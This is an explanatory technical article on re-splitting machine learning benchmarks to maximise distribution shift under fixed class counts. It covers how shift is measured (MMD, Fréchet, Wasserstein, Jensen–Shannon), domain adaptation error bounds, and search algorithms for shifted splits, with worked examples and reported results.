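# Re-splitting benchmarks to maximise distribution shift, and what it does to the ranking of generalisation methods

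## What is a benchmark split, and why make one harder on purpose?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public dataset with a task and an agreed way of scoring. To compare learning methods, researchers train them all on the same portion of the examples, score them on another portion that the trained models have not seen, and rank the methods by score. The division into portions is called the split. Whoever publishes the data usually publishes a split with it, and many later papers use that split unchanged. According to the textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021), TIMIT, a speech dataset whose first prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had a training part and a test part.

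The same data can be divided in many ways, though. A computer can search for a split whose parts differ as much as possible, while each class (each possible answer, such as "cat" or "dog") keeps its share of every part. This usually makes the test harder, because the model is tested on examples unlike the ones it learned from. Many training methods are designed for this situation, and researchers have published rankings of them, each based on a particular split.

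### What the three parts do

The model learns from the training part. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on these examples are mostly right. A model can do this by memorising the examples, so Google's machine learning lesson *Datasets* calls success on different examples the stronger proof. The test part contains those different examples.

The validation part is used to make choices that training leaves open, such as how large the model should be, when to stop, and which saved version to keep. Researchers try the options and keep the one that does best on the validation part. Because they select it by its validation score, that score overstates how good it is. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) gives an upper limit on the average size of this effect. Suppose a team runs N trainings, checks each one q times, and keeps the version with the lowest validation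 loss (a measure of error). Each measured loss is a true value plus a chance fluctuation, because the validation part is finite. If those fluctuations have scale s and no heavier tails than a bell curve, the lowest measured loss is on average at most s√(2 ln(Nq)) below the best true loss. For 20 runs with 50 checks each, the limit is about 3.7 times s. Extra checks raise it only slowly, because their number is inside the logarithm. Shrinking the validation part raises it more, because s grows as the part shrinks.

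The test part plays no role in the choosing, so its score would be free of this bias if people left it alone, but they don't entirely. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to use.

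Choosing validation data is harder when the test data differ from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain why in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Validation examples taken from the training data may favour settings that don't suit the test data, while examples taken from the test data give the method information it is supposed to do without. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use a compromise in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. In its wildlife dataset, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras, so the validation photographs differ from the training photographs in roughly the way the test photographs do.

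### Why the score depends on the draw

The way a dataset is divided into training and test parts can greatly change a classifier's score. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, for example, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used a popular set of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, not on the images themselves. They divided the published training pool into five parts and tested on each in turn, after training on the other four. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5) was 0.992 in these tests but 0.496 on the published test set.

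If a team pooled all 5,856 images and drew a new test set at random, about nine in ten of its images would come from the old training set, where the file properties reveal the diagnosis. A model relying on that shortcut would therefore still score well. The experiment proves that the shortcut exists and that a random re-split would hide its failure elsewhere. It does not prove that ordinary image classifiers use the shortcut, since they receive pixels and not file sizes.

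### Four ways to divide the same data

The standard split is the one that came with the data. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues point out in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that in language datasets it often just follows the order in which the texts appeared. A standard split can contain an unplanned shift. Vangala and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell which part of the X-ray data an image came from. It scored 0.697 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and 0.898 for the normal X-rays alone. They could not find out why the parts differ, because the released data don't record where or how each image was made.

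A random split divides the data by chance, usually keeping the class proportions equal (a stratified split), so the parts resemble each other on average. A single draw can still be uneven, and equal class proportions don't guarantee that the data's other features are balanced, as *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) notes. Researchers still disagree about whether random or standard splits give the fairer ranking.

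A third option is to divide by recorded source. Examples from one source, such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style, form a domain, and the test set contains only domains absent from training. DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built from seven image datasets, holds out each domain in turn and trains on the rest. Scores can drop a lot on unseen domains. With small image patches cut from five hospitals' tissue slides, the ordinary models that Koh and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from an unseen hospital.

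Some of a gap like that may not come from the shift, because the two scores come from different test images and one hospital's slides may be harder to read. Koh and colleagues illustrate this problem with photographs of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and a detector will do worse on dense wheat whatever it trained on. So for wheat, they tested on the same countries both times and changed only whether the training set included some images from those countries. Accuracy was 63.3% with those images and 49.6% without them, and one can fairly attribute that difference to the shift.

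The fourth way needs no record of sources. A researcher chooses a measure of distance between two sets of examples, and an algorithm searches for the split that maximises it. This is the maximally shifted split, which some papers call adversarial. Søgaard and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort of moving one cloud of points onto another. Pintelas and Livieris used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and kept the parts at a preset size ratio, such as 30 to 70. Neither search is guaranteed to find the true maximum.

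*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) falls between the third way and the fourth. It re-splits about 45,000 recorded driving scenes to test models that predict where vehicles will go. Each scene is scored on one chosen property, such as how dangerous it is for the vehicle, and the top 15% go in the test part. This makes it clear from the start what the split varies, whereas with a maximally shifted split that may have to be worked out afterwards.

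All of these rearrange existing examples, so re-splitting slides from five hospitals cannot test a model on a sixth. The alternative is to gather new data, as Benjamin Recht and colleagues did in 2019 for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, following the original collection process as closely as they could. The web note *train test split* (2025) gives a short account. Søgaard and colleagues regard new samples as the better test and biased splits as the fallback, but only experiments can show how well results on biased splits predict results on new samples. Re-splitting is cheaper, and Navarro and colleagues stress that it also keeps the format and quality of the data the same, so neither can be the cause of a drop in performance.

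All of these splits also require researchers to control the model's training data. Researchers mostly can't do this for large language models trained on much of the web, so re-splitting only suits settings where someone trains or fine-tunes a model on a known dataset.

### What can shift

Here x is an input, y is its label, and p and q are the distributions of the training and test data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three cases of distribution shift, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) does so more compactly.

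In covariate shift, the inputs change between training (p) and test (q) but the rule from input to label stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x). This happens when a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. In label shift, the class proportions change but each class looks the same, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, flu is more common in January than in June, but its symptoms are the same. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the rule changes, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). For example, the same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

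The class-count constraint, which keeps each class's share the same in every part, rules out label shift but does not guarantee that only covariate shift remains. Suppose the training part has black cats and white dogs, and the test part has white cats and black dogs. The class counts match, as do the numbers of black and white animals, and every animal keeps its original label. Yet a model that classified by colour would get every test animal wrong, because the relation between colour and label has flipped. Whether this counts as a change in the inputs or in the rule linking inputs to labels depends on which features one looks at.

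Any generalisation method has to assume that something stays constant. Dive into Deep Learning observes that if the inputs stay the same but every label may flip, no method can detect the change, let alone handle it.

### The methods in the rankings

Four training methods recur in this literature. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training examples and ignores their domains. CORAL adds a penalty when the means and covariances of the network's features differ between domains. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from those features, and trains the main network to produce features that make this prediction fail. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight to whichever domain currently has the largest error.

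ERM is the baseline. The other three are generalisation methods, each based on a different assumption about what carries over to new data. All three require a domain label for every training example.

### Why anyone would want a harder split

One reason to make a split harder is the suspicion that random splits make models look better than they are, as in the X-ray case. A random split tends to put examples very similar to the test examples in the training set, so a model can score well without having learned much that applies to other data. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, proposes excluding any test example that is too similar to a training example.

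The other reason to compute a split is that source labels often weren't recorded, and those that exist can be too crude. Koh and colleagues also tried dividing driving scenes by location and restaurant reviews by user, but saw no appreciable drop in performance and left those datasets out. Data from different hospitals or cities don't necessarily differ in ways that make a model perform worse, and computing a split lets researchers target such differences directly.

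However, test scenes that differ from the training scenes are not always harder. One of the splits by Navarro and colleagues held out unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long straight roads. The simplest model, which uses neither the map nor the other vehicles, did slightly better on these than on scenes like those it was trained on. The other four models had errors 8 to 37% higher. The error, shown in the table below, is the distance in metres between where a vehicle ended up and the nearest of a model's six guesses, measured on the test part of each split.

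| Model | Random split | Many irrelevant road users | Dangerous scenes | Unusual road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.327 | 2.944 | 2.356 | 2.934 |
| AutoBot | 2.500 | 3.344 | 3.348 | 3.455 |
| MTR | 3.323 | 3.925 | 3.522 | 3.486 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.330 | 5.452 | 4.142 | 4.555 |
| Simple baseline | 10.692 | 12.758 | 11.294 | 7.676 |

On the random split, test errors were on average within 1% of validation errors. On the three shifted splits, the average distance errors rose by 9 to 24%. Yet the order of the five models is the same in every column. The order does change on another measure, average error along the whole path, where AutoBot drops below the simple baseline on the unusual roads. Each model had only one training run per split, so small gaps mean little, such as the near-tie between AutoBot and MTR in the last column.

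These are different architectures, and most of their scores are far apart, whereas the scores of generalisation methods are close together. Averaged over the seven DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on data from the training domains, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in 2020 got 67.2% for CORAL, 67.0% for ERM, 66.4% for DANN and 65.5% for group DRO. All four are within two points of each other, and a change of split can move a single method by ten or more. If a harder split lowered every score by the same amount, the order would not change. But the methods assume that different things stay constant, and a new split can make one method's assumption hold and another's fail. To find out whether the order changes with the split, someone has to run the same methods on the same data under both splits.

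## How is the shift between two parts of a dataset measured?

Measuring the shift between two parts of a dataset requires a feature extractor and a formula. The feature extractor, often a neural network, turns each example into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The formula turns the two collections of vectors into a single number, the shift statistic. The choice of extractor and the choice of formula both affect which differences the statistic captures.

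### Four formulas

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap that any function in a chosen class can show between its average on one sample and its average on the other. The class comes from a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two examples are. The squared MMD then has a simple form:

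MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one part and y and y′ from the other. The result is large when examples resemble their own part more than they resemble the other part.

With a linear kernel, k(x, y) is the dot product of the two vectors, and the MMD is the distance between the two average feature vectors. Parts with the same average get a linear MMD of zero, however much they differ otherwise. The RBF (or Gaussian) kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 when two examples are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With this kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Statisticians call kernels with this property characteristic, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the linear kernel as an example of a kernel that is not characteristic.

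The number γ sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. If γ is very small, the RBF version behaves like the linear one, because MMD² is then roughly 2γ times the squared distance between the averages. If γ is very large, no two distinct examples count as similar, and all splits of the same size get almost the same value. A common rule is to set the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs of examples, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes.

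Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, set the kernel parameter γ to 1 throughout and later judged this a poor choice, especially for features with many dimensions. On four of their six datasets the MMD stayed below 0.001 for every split, while on tissue slides it reached about 0.2. Too narrow a kernel could explain the low values. They recommend setting γ to 1 divided by the number of dimensions instead.

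The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each part's features and compares the two fits. If the fits have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. No other property of the data's distribution affects it. Gretton and colleagues illustrate the MMD with a Gaussian and a more sharply peaked Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The MMD with an RBF kernel distinguishes the two, although their Fréchet distance is zero.

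The Wasserstein distance depends on a transport plan, which states how much of each training example's weight goes to each test example. The distance is the average length of the journey under the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = minimum over plans of the mean of c(x, y)

where c is the distance between two examples. Finding the cheapest plan exactly for n examples takes on the order of n³ log n steps, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), whereas computing the MMD takes about n².

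A toy case shows how these disagree. Suppose each example has only one feature and each part has two examples. (The RBF column includes each example's similarity to itself.)

| Feature values in the two parts | Linear MMD | RBF MMD, γ = 1 | Fréchet | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 and 0, 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 and 3, 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 9 | 3 |
| 0, 0 and 30, 30 | 30 | 1.41 | 900 | 30 |

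Linear MMD does not detect the difference in spread in the top row. RBF MMD cannot exceed √2, so it is nearly the same for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 30, while the Fréchet distance grows with the square of the gap. Maximising one of these statistics may therefore produce a different split from maximising another.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two lists of probabilities, P and Q. It measures how far each is from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 and averages the two results:

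JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i))

Suppose a network gives the examples in one part average probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for two classes, and those in the other part (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.168 bits for the first part and 0.126 bits for the second, so the JSD, which is their average, is 0.147 bits.

Pintelas and Livieris split data using this kind of average, but averaging loses information. If the network assigns probability 1 to the first class for half the examples in one part and to the second class for the rest, the average is (0.5, 0.5). The average is the same for a part where the network assigns each class probability 0.5 on every example, so the JSD between the two parts is zero.

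These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) measured Fréchet distances in benchmarks whose standard splits put different classes in the training and test parts. For a dataset of bird photographs, the standard split scored 52.6 and random splits about 4.9. For car photographs, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3. Some of the splits they built scored over 200, so the standard car split was close to a random one, even though its test part contained only new car models. They warn that values from different datasets may not be comparable.

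MMD follows a similar pattern on Napoli and White's tissue slides. The MMD between the training and validation parts was 0.00001 for a random split, 0.014 when they held out a hospital, and 0.206 when they used an algorithm to search for the split with the largest shift. By this measure, at least, holding out a hospital produces much less shift than is possible with these slides.

### What the features make visible

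If the feature extractor discards a difference, no formula applied to the features can measure it. Pintelas and Livieris used a network trained on ImageNet and then frozen, so that their own tasks would not influence the features. Such a network responds to whatever helped it distinguish ImageNet's categories, such as shapes, textures and backgrounds. It may barely respond to a change of scanner, even when that change matters a great deal for tissue slides.

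Preparing the images can also remove information. Pintelas and Livieris resized images to 224 by 224 pixels, and one of the datasets they used was the collection of children's chest X-rays in which file properties revealed the diagnosis. A network that receives only the resized pixels has no direct access to an image's original dimensions or file size. A split computed from the network's features could therefore score as highly shifted while file properties still predict the diagnosis in both parts.

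Napoli and White first tuned their network on the task. They argue that the resulting features are the ones most closely tied to the model's answers, so a large distance between the two parts' features points to a difference that the model has not learned to ignore. Tuning also suppresses differences that didn't matter for the training labels, even if they would matter elsewhere, and it makes the split depend on one architecture, one training run and the labels of examples that the researchers later hold out.

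In the one dataset where they compared tuned and untuned features, the choice had no clear effect on final accuracy. They used each split to choose a model's settings, then tested the model on a domain from which it had seen only unlabelled images. With a linear kernel, accuracy was 76.9% with tuning and 75.6% without. With an RBF kernel, it was 75.2% with tuning and 76.4% without. These differences are within the margin of error. But similar accuracies don't show that the splits were similar, and anyone comparing methods on a split needs to know how its two parts differ.

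For text, Søgaard and colleagues applied the Wasserstein distance to word counts. Word counts capture changes in topic and vocabulary but ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical. They also ignore similarity in meaning, so "film" and "movie" are as different as any other two words. Tests of whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar words use a separate statistic, compound divergence.

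### How distance relates to error

Researchers maximise these distances partly because a theorem connects them to error. Napoli and White use it in this form:

R(V) ≤ R(T) + MMD(T, V) + λ

R(T) and R(V) are a model's errors on the training part T and the validation part V. The term λ is essentially the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both parts.

The proof compares the trained model h with the best joint model h\*. On the validation part, the error of h is at most its disagreement with h\* plus the error of h\*. How much two models disagree on an example depends only on the input, so their average disagreement on the validation part exceeds that on the training part by at most the MMD. On the training part, the disagreement between h and h\* is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on the two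 parts.

The middle step requires the disagreement between the models to be one of the functions over which the MMD takes its maximum. This is not guaranteed when the models are deep networks and the RBF kernel is chosen for convenience. Napoli and White acknowledge that the choice of kernel determines whether the MMD predicts the gap between training and validation loss.

The full theorem, in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, applies to samples drawn at random from two populations and includes extra terms for sampling error. For an RBF kernel and m examples in each part, these terms total 4/√m + 2√(ln(2/δ)/2m), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence, they add about 0.21 to the bound for 1,000 examples per part and 0.07 for 10,000. They don't apply directly to a maximally shifted split, because an algorithm that sorts examples into unlike parts isn't drawing them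 at random. The short bound can still hold for the examples in the two parts, but it doesn't cover new ones.

λ is large when no single model can do well on both parts, which can happen even when the MMD is zero. Suppose the features record only colour in the earlier example, where the training part has black cats and white dogs and the test part has white cats and black dogs. Both parts are half black and half white, so the MMD is zero. But any rule based on colour gives the same answer for a training animal and a test animal of the same colour, and is right about only one of them. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so λ = 1. The bound then allows a model to make no errors in training and get every test animal wrong.

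In domain adaptation, people adapt a model to new data that usually have no labels, so they must label some of the new data before they can calculate λ. A researcher who re-splits a dataset already has labels for both parts, and could roughly estimate λ by training one model on a mixture of the two and testing it on held-out examples from each.

Making the distance small does not make λ small. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) gives a similar bound for the Wasserstein distance, with the same warning. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment with DANN, which trains features to make it hard to tell which domain an example came from. The lowest joint error achievable with DANN's features was much higher than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. DANN had made the domains look alike partly by losing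 information the task needed.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a hard task, because the bound only limits how bad the error can be. If every validation photograph is darker than every training photograph, the distance may be huge, but a model that ignores brightness will do just as well on both. The survey gives a mathematical example in which the divergence between two domains is close to its maximum, yet the best model for the first makes no errors on the second. The driving scenes with unusual roads, which turned out to be mostly straight, were a similar case in practice. Napoli and White point out that maximising the MMD doesn't necessarily maximise the bound either, since the training error R(T) also changes with the split.

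### Shift over all inputs and shift within a class

A distance over all inputs can miss large shifts within the classes. Suppose the features in the cats and dogs example also record shape, with black = 1, white = −1, cat-shaped = 1 and dog-shaped = −1. The training part has black cats at (1, 1) and white dogs at (−1, −1), while the test part has white cats at (−1, 1) and black dogs at (1, −1). Both parts have an average of (0, 0), so the linear MMD over all inputs is zero. But the average for the cats moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), a distance of 2. The dogs move equally far in the opposite direction, so the two shifts cancel.

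An RBF kernel with γ = 1 does detect the change, with an MMD of 0.98 over all inputs and 1.40 within each class. In general, when the class proportions are the same in both parts, the overall MMD can't exceed the average of the within-class MMDs, weighted by class size. If the proportions differ, the overall MMD can be large even when each class has the same distribution in both parts. This is one reason to keep the class counts fixed.

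Pintelas and Livieris maximise the JSD within each class separately, while Napoli and White maximise the MMD over all inputs, subject to the class-count constraint. This can lead to different kinds of test. An algorithm that treats each class separately may put black cats and white dogs in the training part, because swapping the colours within either class would give the same JSD. This creates a false link between colour and label in the training part, which is reversed in the test part. Maximising the linear MMD over all inputs would favour putting the black animals of both classes together, since opposite shifts in the two classes cancel. A model would then be tested on animals of an unfamiliar colour, but colour would not have predicted the label in training. A method that does well on one of these tests could do badly on the other.

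### When the relation between input and label changes

None of the four formulas uses the labels when computed over all inputs. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the test part would therefore leave every distance the same, but a previously perfect model would get every cat and dog wrong. Distances computed within each class would change, because the labels define the classes. But they would also change if cats looked different in some harmless way, so the distances alone don't show which of the two happened.

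One remedy is to measure the distance between the two parts using inputs and labels together. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) uses such a distance to derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's errors in two domains, for models whose outputs don't change too abruptly. To use such a distance, one has to choose how much weight to give differences in labels relative to differences in features.

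Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, instead measured the two kinds of change separately for several image datasets. For input shift, they trained pairs of models to disagree as much as possible in one domain and as little as possible in the other. For the relation between input and label, they trained one model on each domain and measured how much the two models conflicted. Their own dataset, of everyday objects in varied settings, had about the same input shift as PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (0.338 against 0.325). But its label measure was much lower (0.152 against 0.434, using the lower of the two values reported for each dataset).

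Zhang and colleagues also derive a minimum test error, which is the higher value of the label measure minus the input shift and the training error. For PACS, a model with no training error has a minimum of 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.21, so it should get at least 21% of test images wrong. Napoli and White's models had average errors of only 16 to 20% on PACS. The set-ups differ, since those models trained on three styles instead of two and also saw unlabelled images in the fourth. Still, the estimated minimum looks too high, possibly because of how Zhang and colleagues measured label change. A model trained on photographs makes mistakes on sketches because they look unfamiliar, and the measure counts those mistakes as a change in the rule, even though the correct label for a dog is the same in both styles.

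*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of molecules and other graph data, builds both kinds of shift from the same property. With coloured handwritten digits, for instance, one split puts different colours in the training and test parts, while another keeps all the colours in both parts but changes which digits they tend to go with. Gui and colleagues note that the second kind inevitably changes the inputs as well, because linking a colour to a label also links it to the shapes that determine the label.

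The distinction affected how methods compared. On molecules split by size, a method called DIR did well against its rivals if the link between size and label changed, but failed if only the sizes of the test molecules were different.

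## How does an algorithm find the most shifted split while keeping class counts fixed?

A shift statistic scores an existing split. Finding the split with the highest score is harder, because even a small dataset can be divided in a huge number of ways.

Call the whole dataset S, the training part T and the held-out part V. V can be a validation part or a test part, since the search works the same way for both. The user fixes a holdout fraction h, which is the share of examples that goes into V. With the MMD as the shift statistic, the problem is:

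maximise MMD(T, V), subject to |V_c| = h|S_c| for every class c

Here |S_c| is the number of examples of class c in the dataset, and |V_c| is the number of those in V. The condition after the comma is the class-count constraint. With 100 examples, 50 in each of two classes, and h = 0.5, about 1.6 × 10²⁸ assignments satisfy it. A computer scoring a billion of them per second would need roughly 500 billion years to score them all.

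### A worked example

Suppose each example has a single feature. Class A lies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and class B at 10, 11, 12, 13. Each part must receive four examples, and the shift statistic is the linear MMD, the distance between the two parts' averages.

Without the class-count constraint, there are 35 ways to form two halves. The most shifted one puts all of class A in one part and all of class B in the other. The averages are 1.5 and 11.5, so the shift is 10. This split is useless as a test, because a model trained only on class A has no examples of class B to learn from. Napoli and White impose the constraint because data may cluster by class, in which case a free search can put a whole class in one part.

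If each part must have two examples of each class, 18 possible splits remain. The most shifted is {0, 1, 10, 11} against {2, 3, 12, 13}, with averages of 5.5 and 7.5, so the largest possible shift falls from 10 to 2. The gap between the classes no longer contributes, and the remaining shift arises because each class's average is 2 higher in the second part.

Movements in opposite directions cancel, as with the black and white cats and dogs. The split {0, 1, 12, 13} against {2, 3, 10, 11} also moves each class by 2, but both parts average 6.5. An algorithm that divides each class separately can produce either split.

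| Split | Linear MMD | RBF MMD, γ = 1 | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13} | 10 | 0.89 | 100 |
| {0, 1, 10, 11} and {2, 3, 12, 13} | 2 | 0.76 | 4 |
| {0, 1, 12, 13} and {2, 3, 10, 11} | 0 | 0.76 | 3.96 |

The RBF kernel gives the last two splits the same score. Examples from different classes are so far apart that their similarity at γ = 1 is almost zero, so the overall MMD depends only on how far each class moves, not on the direction. Napoli and White also used γ = 1, and they tuned their features on the labels, which tends to push classes apart. Their search maximises the shift over all inputs, but in practice it may therefore have behaved much like a search within each class.

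### Why exact solutions are out of reach

In the worked example, we can find the most shifted split by sorting each class and putting its lowest values in one part and its highest in the other. With many features, there is no single order to sort by. Søgaard and colleagues say that selecting the worst-case split is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They suggest a proof using the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) but don't give the details.

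*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) proves that a closely related problem is computationally hard. DataSAIL is a software package that splits biological data so that test molecules don't closely resemble training molecules. It minimises the leakage, L, the total similarity over all pairs of examples in different parts of the split. The user sets the size of each part and the class counts, with some tolerance.

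The proof starts from the problem of dividing a network's nodes into equal groups while cutting as few links as possible, which is already known to be NP-hard. Each node is treated as an example, and two examples have similarity 1 if a link joins them and 0 otherwise. The leakage of a split is then the number of links it cuts, so a fast algorithm for finding the split with the least leakage would also solve the network problem. The general problem is still NP-hard with class constraints, because the user may set a tolerance so loose that the constraints exclude nothing.

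For two parts of equal size, minimising leakage and maximising the MMD are the same problem, provided the similarity is the kernel. Let K be the sum of the kernel over all ordered pairs, including each example with itself, and let m be the size of each part. Then

MMD² = (K − 4L)/m²

K and m are the same for every split, so the split with the lowest leakage has the highest MMD. In the worked example, the linear kernel multiplies the two values. K is 52² = 2,704, and the best split has L = 22 × 30 = 660, so MMD² = (2,704 − 4 × 660)/16 = 4 and the MMD is 2.

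Maximising the MMD is therefore also hard if any kernel is allowed, because raising each example's similarity to itself turns any network into a valid kernel without changing which links a split cuts. This applies to the worst case, so a particular set of photographs may be easy to split, although there is usually no way to check that a search has found the true maximum.

### Walking from neighbour to neighbour

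One of the earlier algorithms doesn't compute a shift statistic at all. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera (2012), in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation*, designed it for cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into k parts called folds and use each fold once as the test part while training on the others. For each class, the algorithm does the following:

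1. Pick a random example of the class and put it in the first fold.
2. Go to the nearest example of the same class that has no fold yet, and put it in the same fold.
3. When the fold has its share of the class, continue the walk from there and fill the next fold.

This method is called maximally shifted stratified cross-validation. It keeps class counts fixed by giving every fold its share of each class, but it doesn't coordinate the walks through different classes, so the shift depends on where each walk starts. In the worked example with two folds, a walk through class A from 0 puts {0, 1} in the first fold. If the walk through class B starts at 10, the first fold is {0, 1, 10, 11} and the shift is 2. If it starts at 13, the first fold is {0, 1, 12, 13} and the shift is 0.

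A walk that starts in the middle of a class can also go wrong. From 1 it may go to 2, which leaves 3 and 0 for the second fold, so class A doesn't shift at all. If every starting point is equally likely and a coin toss settles ties, the shift is 2 in 9 cases out of 32, 1 in 12 cases and 0 in 11. A split described as "maximally shifted" may therefore not have the largest possible shift.

Still, these splits had a large effect on comparisons between classifiers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 27 small datasets. As a reference, they averaged scores over 200 ordinary stratified cross-validations and noted which pairs of classifiers differed significantly. They then counted how often a single cross-validation reproduced such a difference. The average rate was 38.9% with ordinary stratified folds and 1.0% with maximally shifted folds. With five folds, 19 of the 36 pairs differed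 significantly in the reference, and none of the 1,900 comparisons on shifted folds reproduced these differences.

A single run could fail even with the same classifier ahead, because it had to be at least as statistically significant as the average of 200 runs. A failure therefore doesn't mean that the rankings reversed. The reference also came from random splits, so the experiment measured agreement with random splits and couldn't show which ranking would hold on new data. It did show that results on shifted folds were less stable. With five folds, average scores took about 63 repetitions to settle, compared with 37 for ordinary stratified folds.

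Søgaard and colleagues also use neighbours, but they ignore the labels. They measure how far apart texts are with the Wasserstein distance and store the texts in a ball tree, an index that groups nearby points to speed up neighbour searches. They then pick a random text as the centre, take its k nearest neighbours as the test set, and use the rest for training and validation. They repeat this with new centres and average the results over five runs.

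The method measures distances between single texts and doesn't compare candidate splits by the distance between their two parts. It relies on the idea that a compact group of texts will be unlike the rest. That is plausible for a group at the edge of the data, but a group in the middle could have almost the same average as the texts around it.

In the worked example, the four examples nearest to any centre, counting the centre itself, make up exactly one class. Real texts rarely separate so neatly, but a neighbour-based split can still change the class proportions. When Søgaard and colleagues tested a model that predicts emojis in tweets, it made 12.5% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but did slightly worse than random guessing on neighbour-based splits. Because the method doesn't fix class counts, we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from unfamiliar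 tweets and how much from a different mix of emojis. But the method also works for tasks that have no classes. Two of their seven tasks were writing headlines and predicting a numerical quality score for translations, where a class-count constraint wouldn't make sense.

### Swapping examples of the same class

*CLUSTERDATASPLIT* (Wecker, Friedrich and Adel, 2020) adapts k-means, a standard way of grouping data. Ordinary k-means assigns each example to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The groups usually differ in size and class proportions, which makes them poor folds, so the adapted version controls both.

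The algorithm represents each text as the average of its word vectors, then standardises these averages and reduces the number of dimensions. It fills the folds one class at a time, starting with the examples that have the largest gap between their distances to the nearest and furthest available centres, because the choice of fold matters most for them. Once a fold has its quota of a class, it receives no more examples of that class. The algorithm then recomputes the centres, finds examples that are nearer to another fold's centre, and swaps them one for one with examples of the same class. It repeats this until no swaps are left or it reaches a set number of rounds. The whole procedure is run from several random starts, and the result with the lowest variance within folds is kept.

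Each centre is an average over all classes, so the swaps can make different classes shift in the same direction. When the folds are equal in size, lowering the variance within them also increases the total shift, measured as the sum over folds of the squared distance between each fold's average and the average of all the other examples. Because this measure is a sum, one fold may be very different from the rest while another is hardly shifted.

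Wecker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether 61,398 sentences and phrases from film reviews were positive or negative. The mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here on a scale to 100) was 93.2 on the clustered folds and 94.9 on random ones. Scores on single clustered folds ranged from 89.8 to 95.2, and the highest was slightly above the score on any random fold. The examples in the lowest-scoring fold were shorter than elsewhere, often phrases that people also find hard to classify, so at least part of the drop may come from harder examples rather than the shift.

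A second test involved sorting 6,458 patents into subject areas. The mean F1 was 53.3 on clustered folds and 55.8 on random ones, and scores on the clustered folds ranged from 43.3 to 61.3. Text length didn't explain the lowest score. Wecker and colleagues suspect that the training folds lacked good examples of rare classes, which can happen even when the class counts are right.

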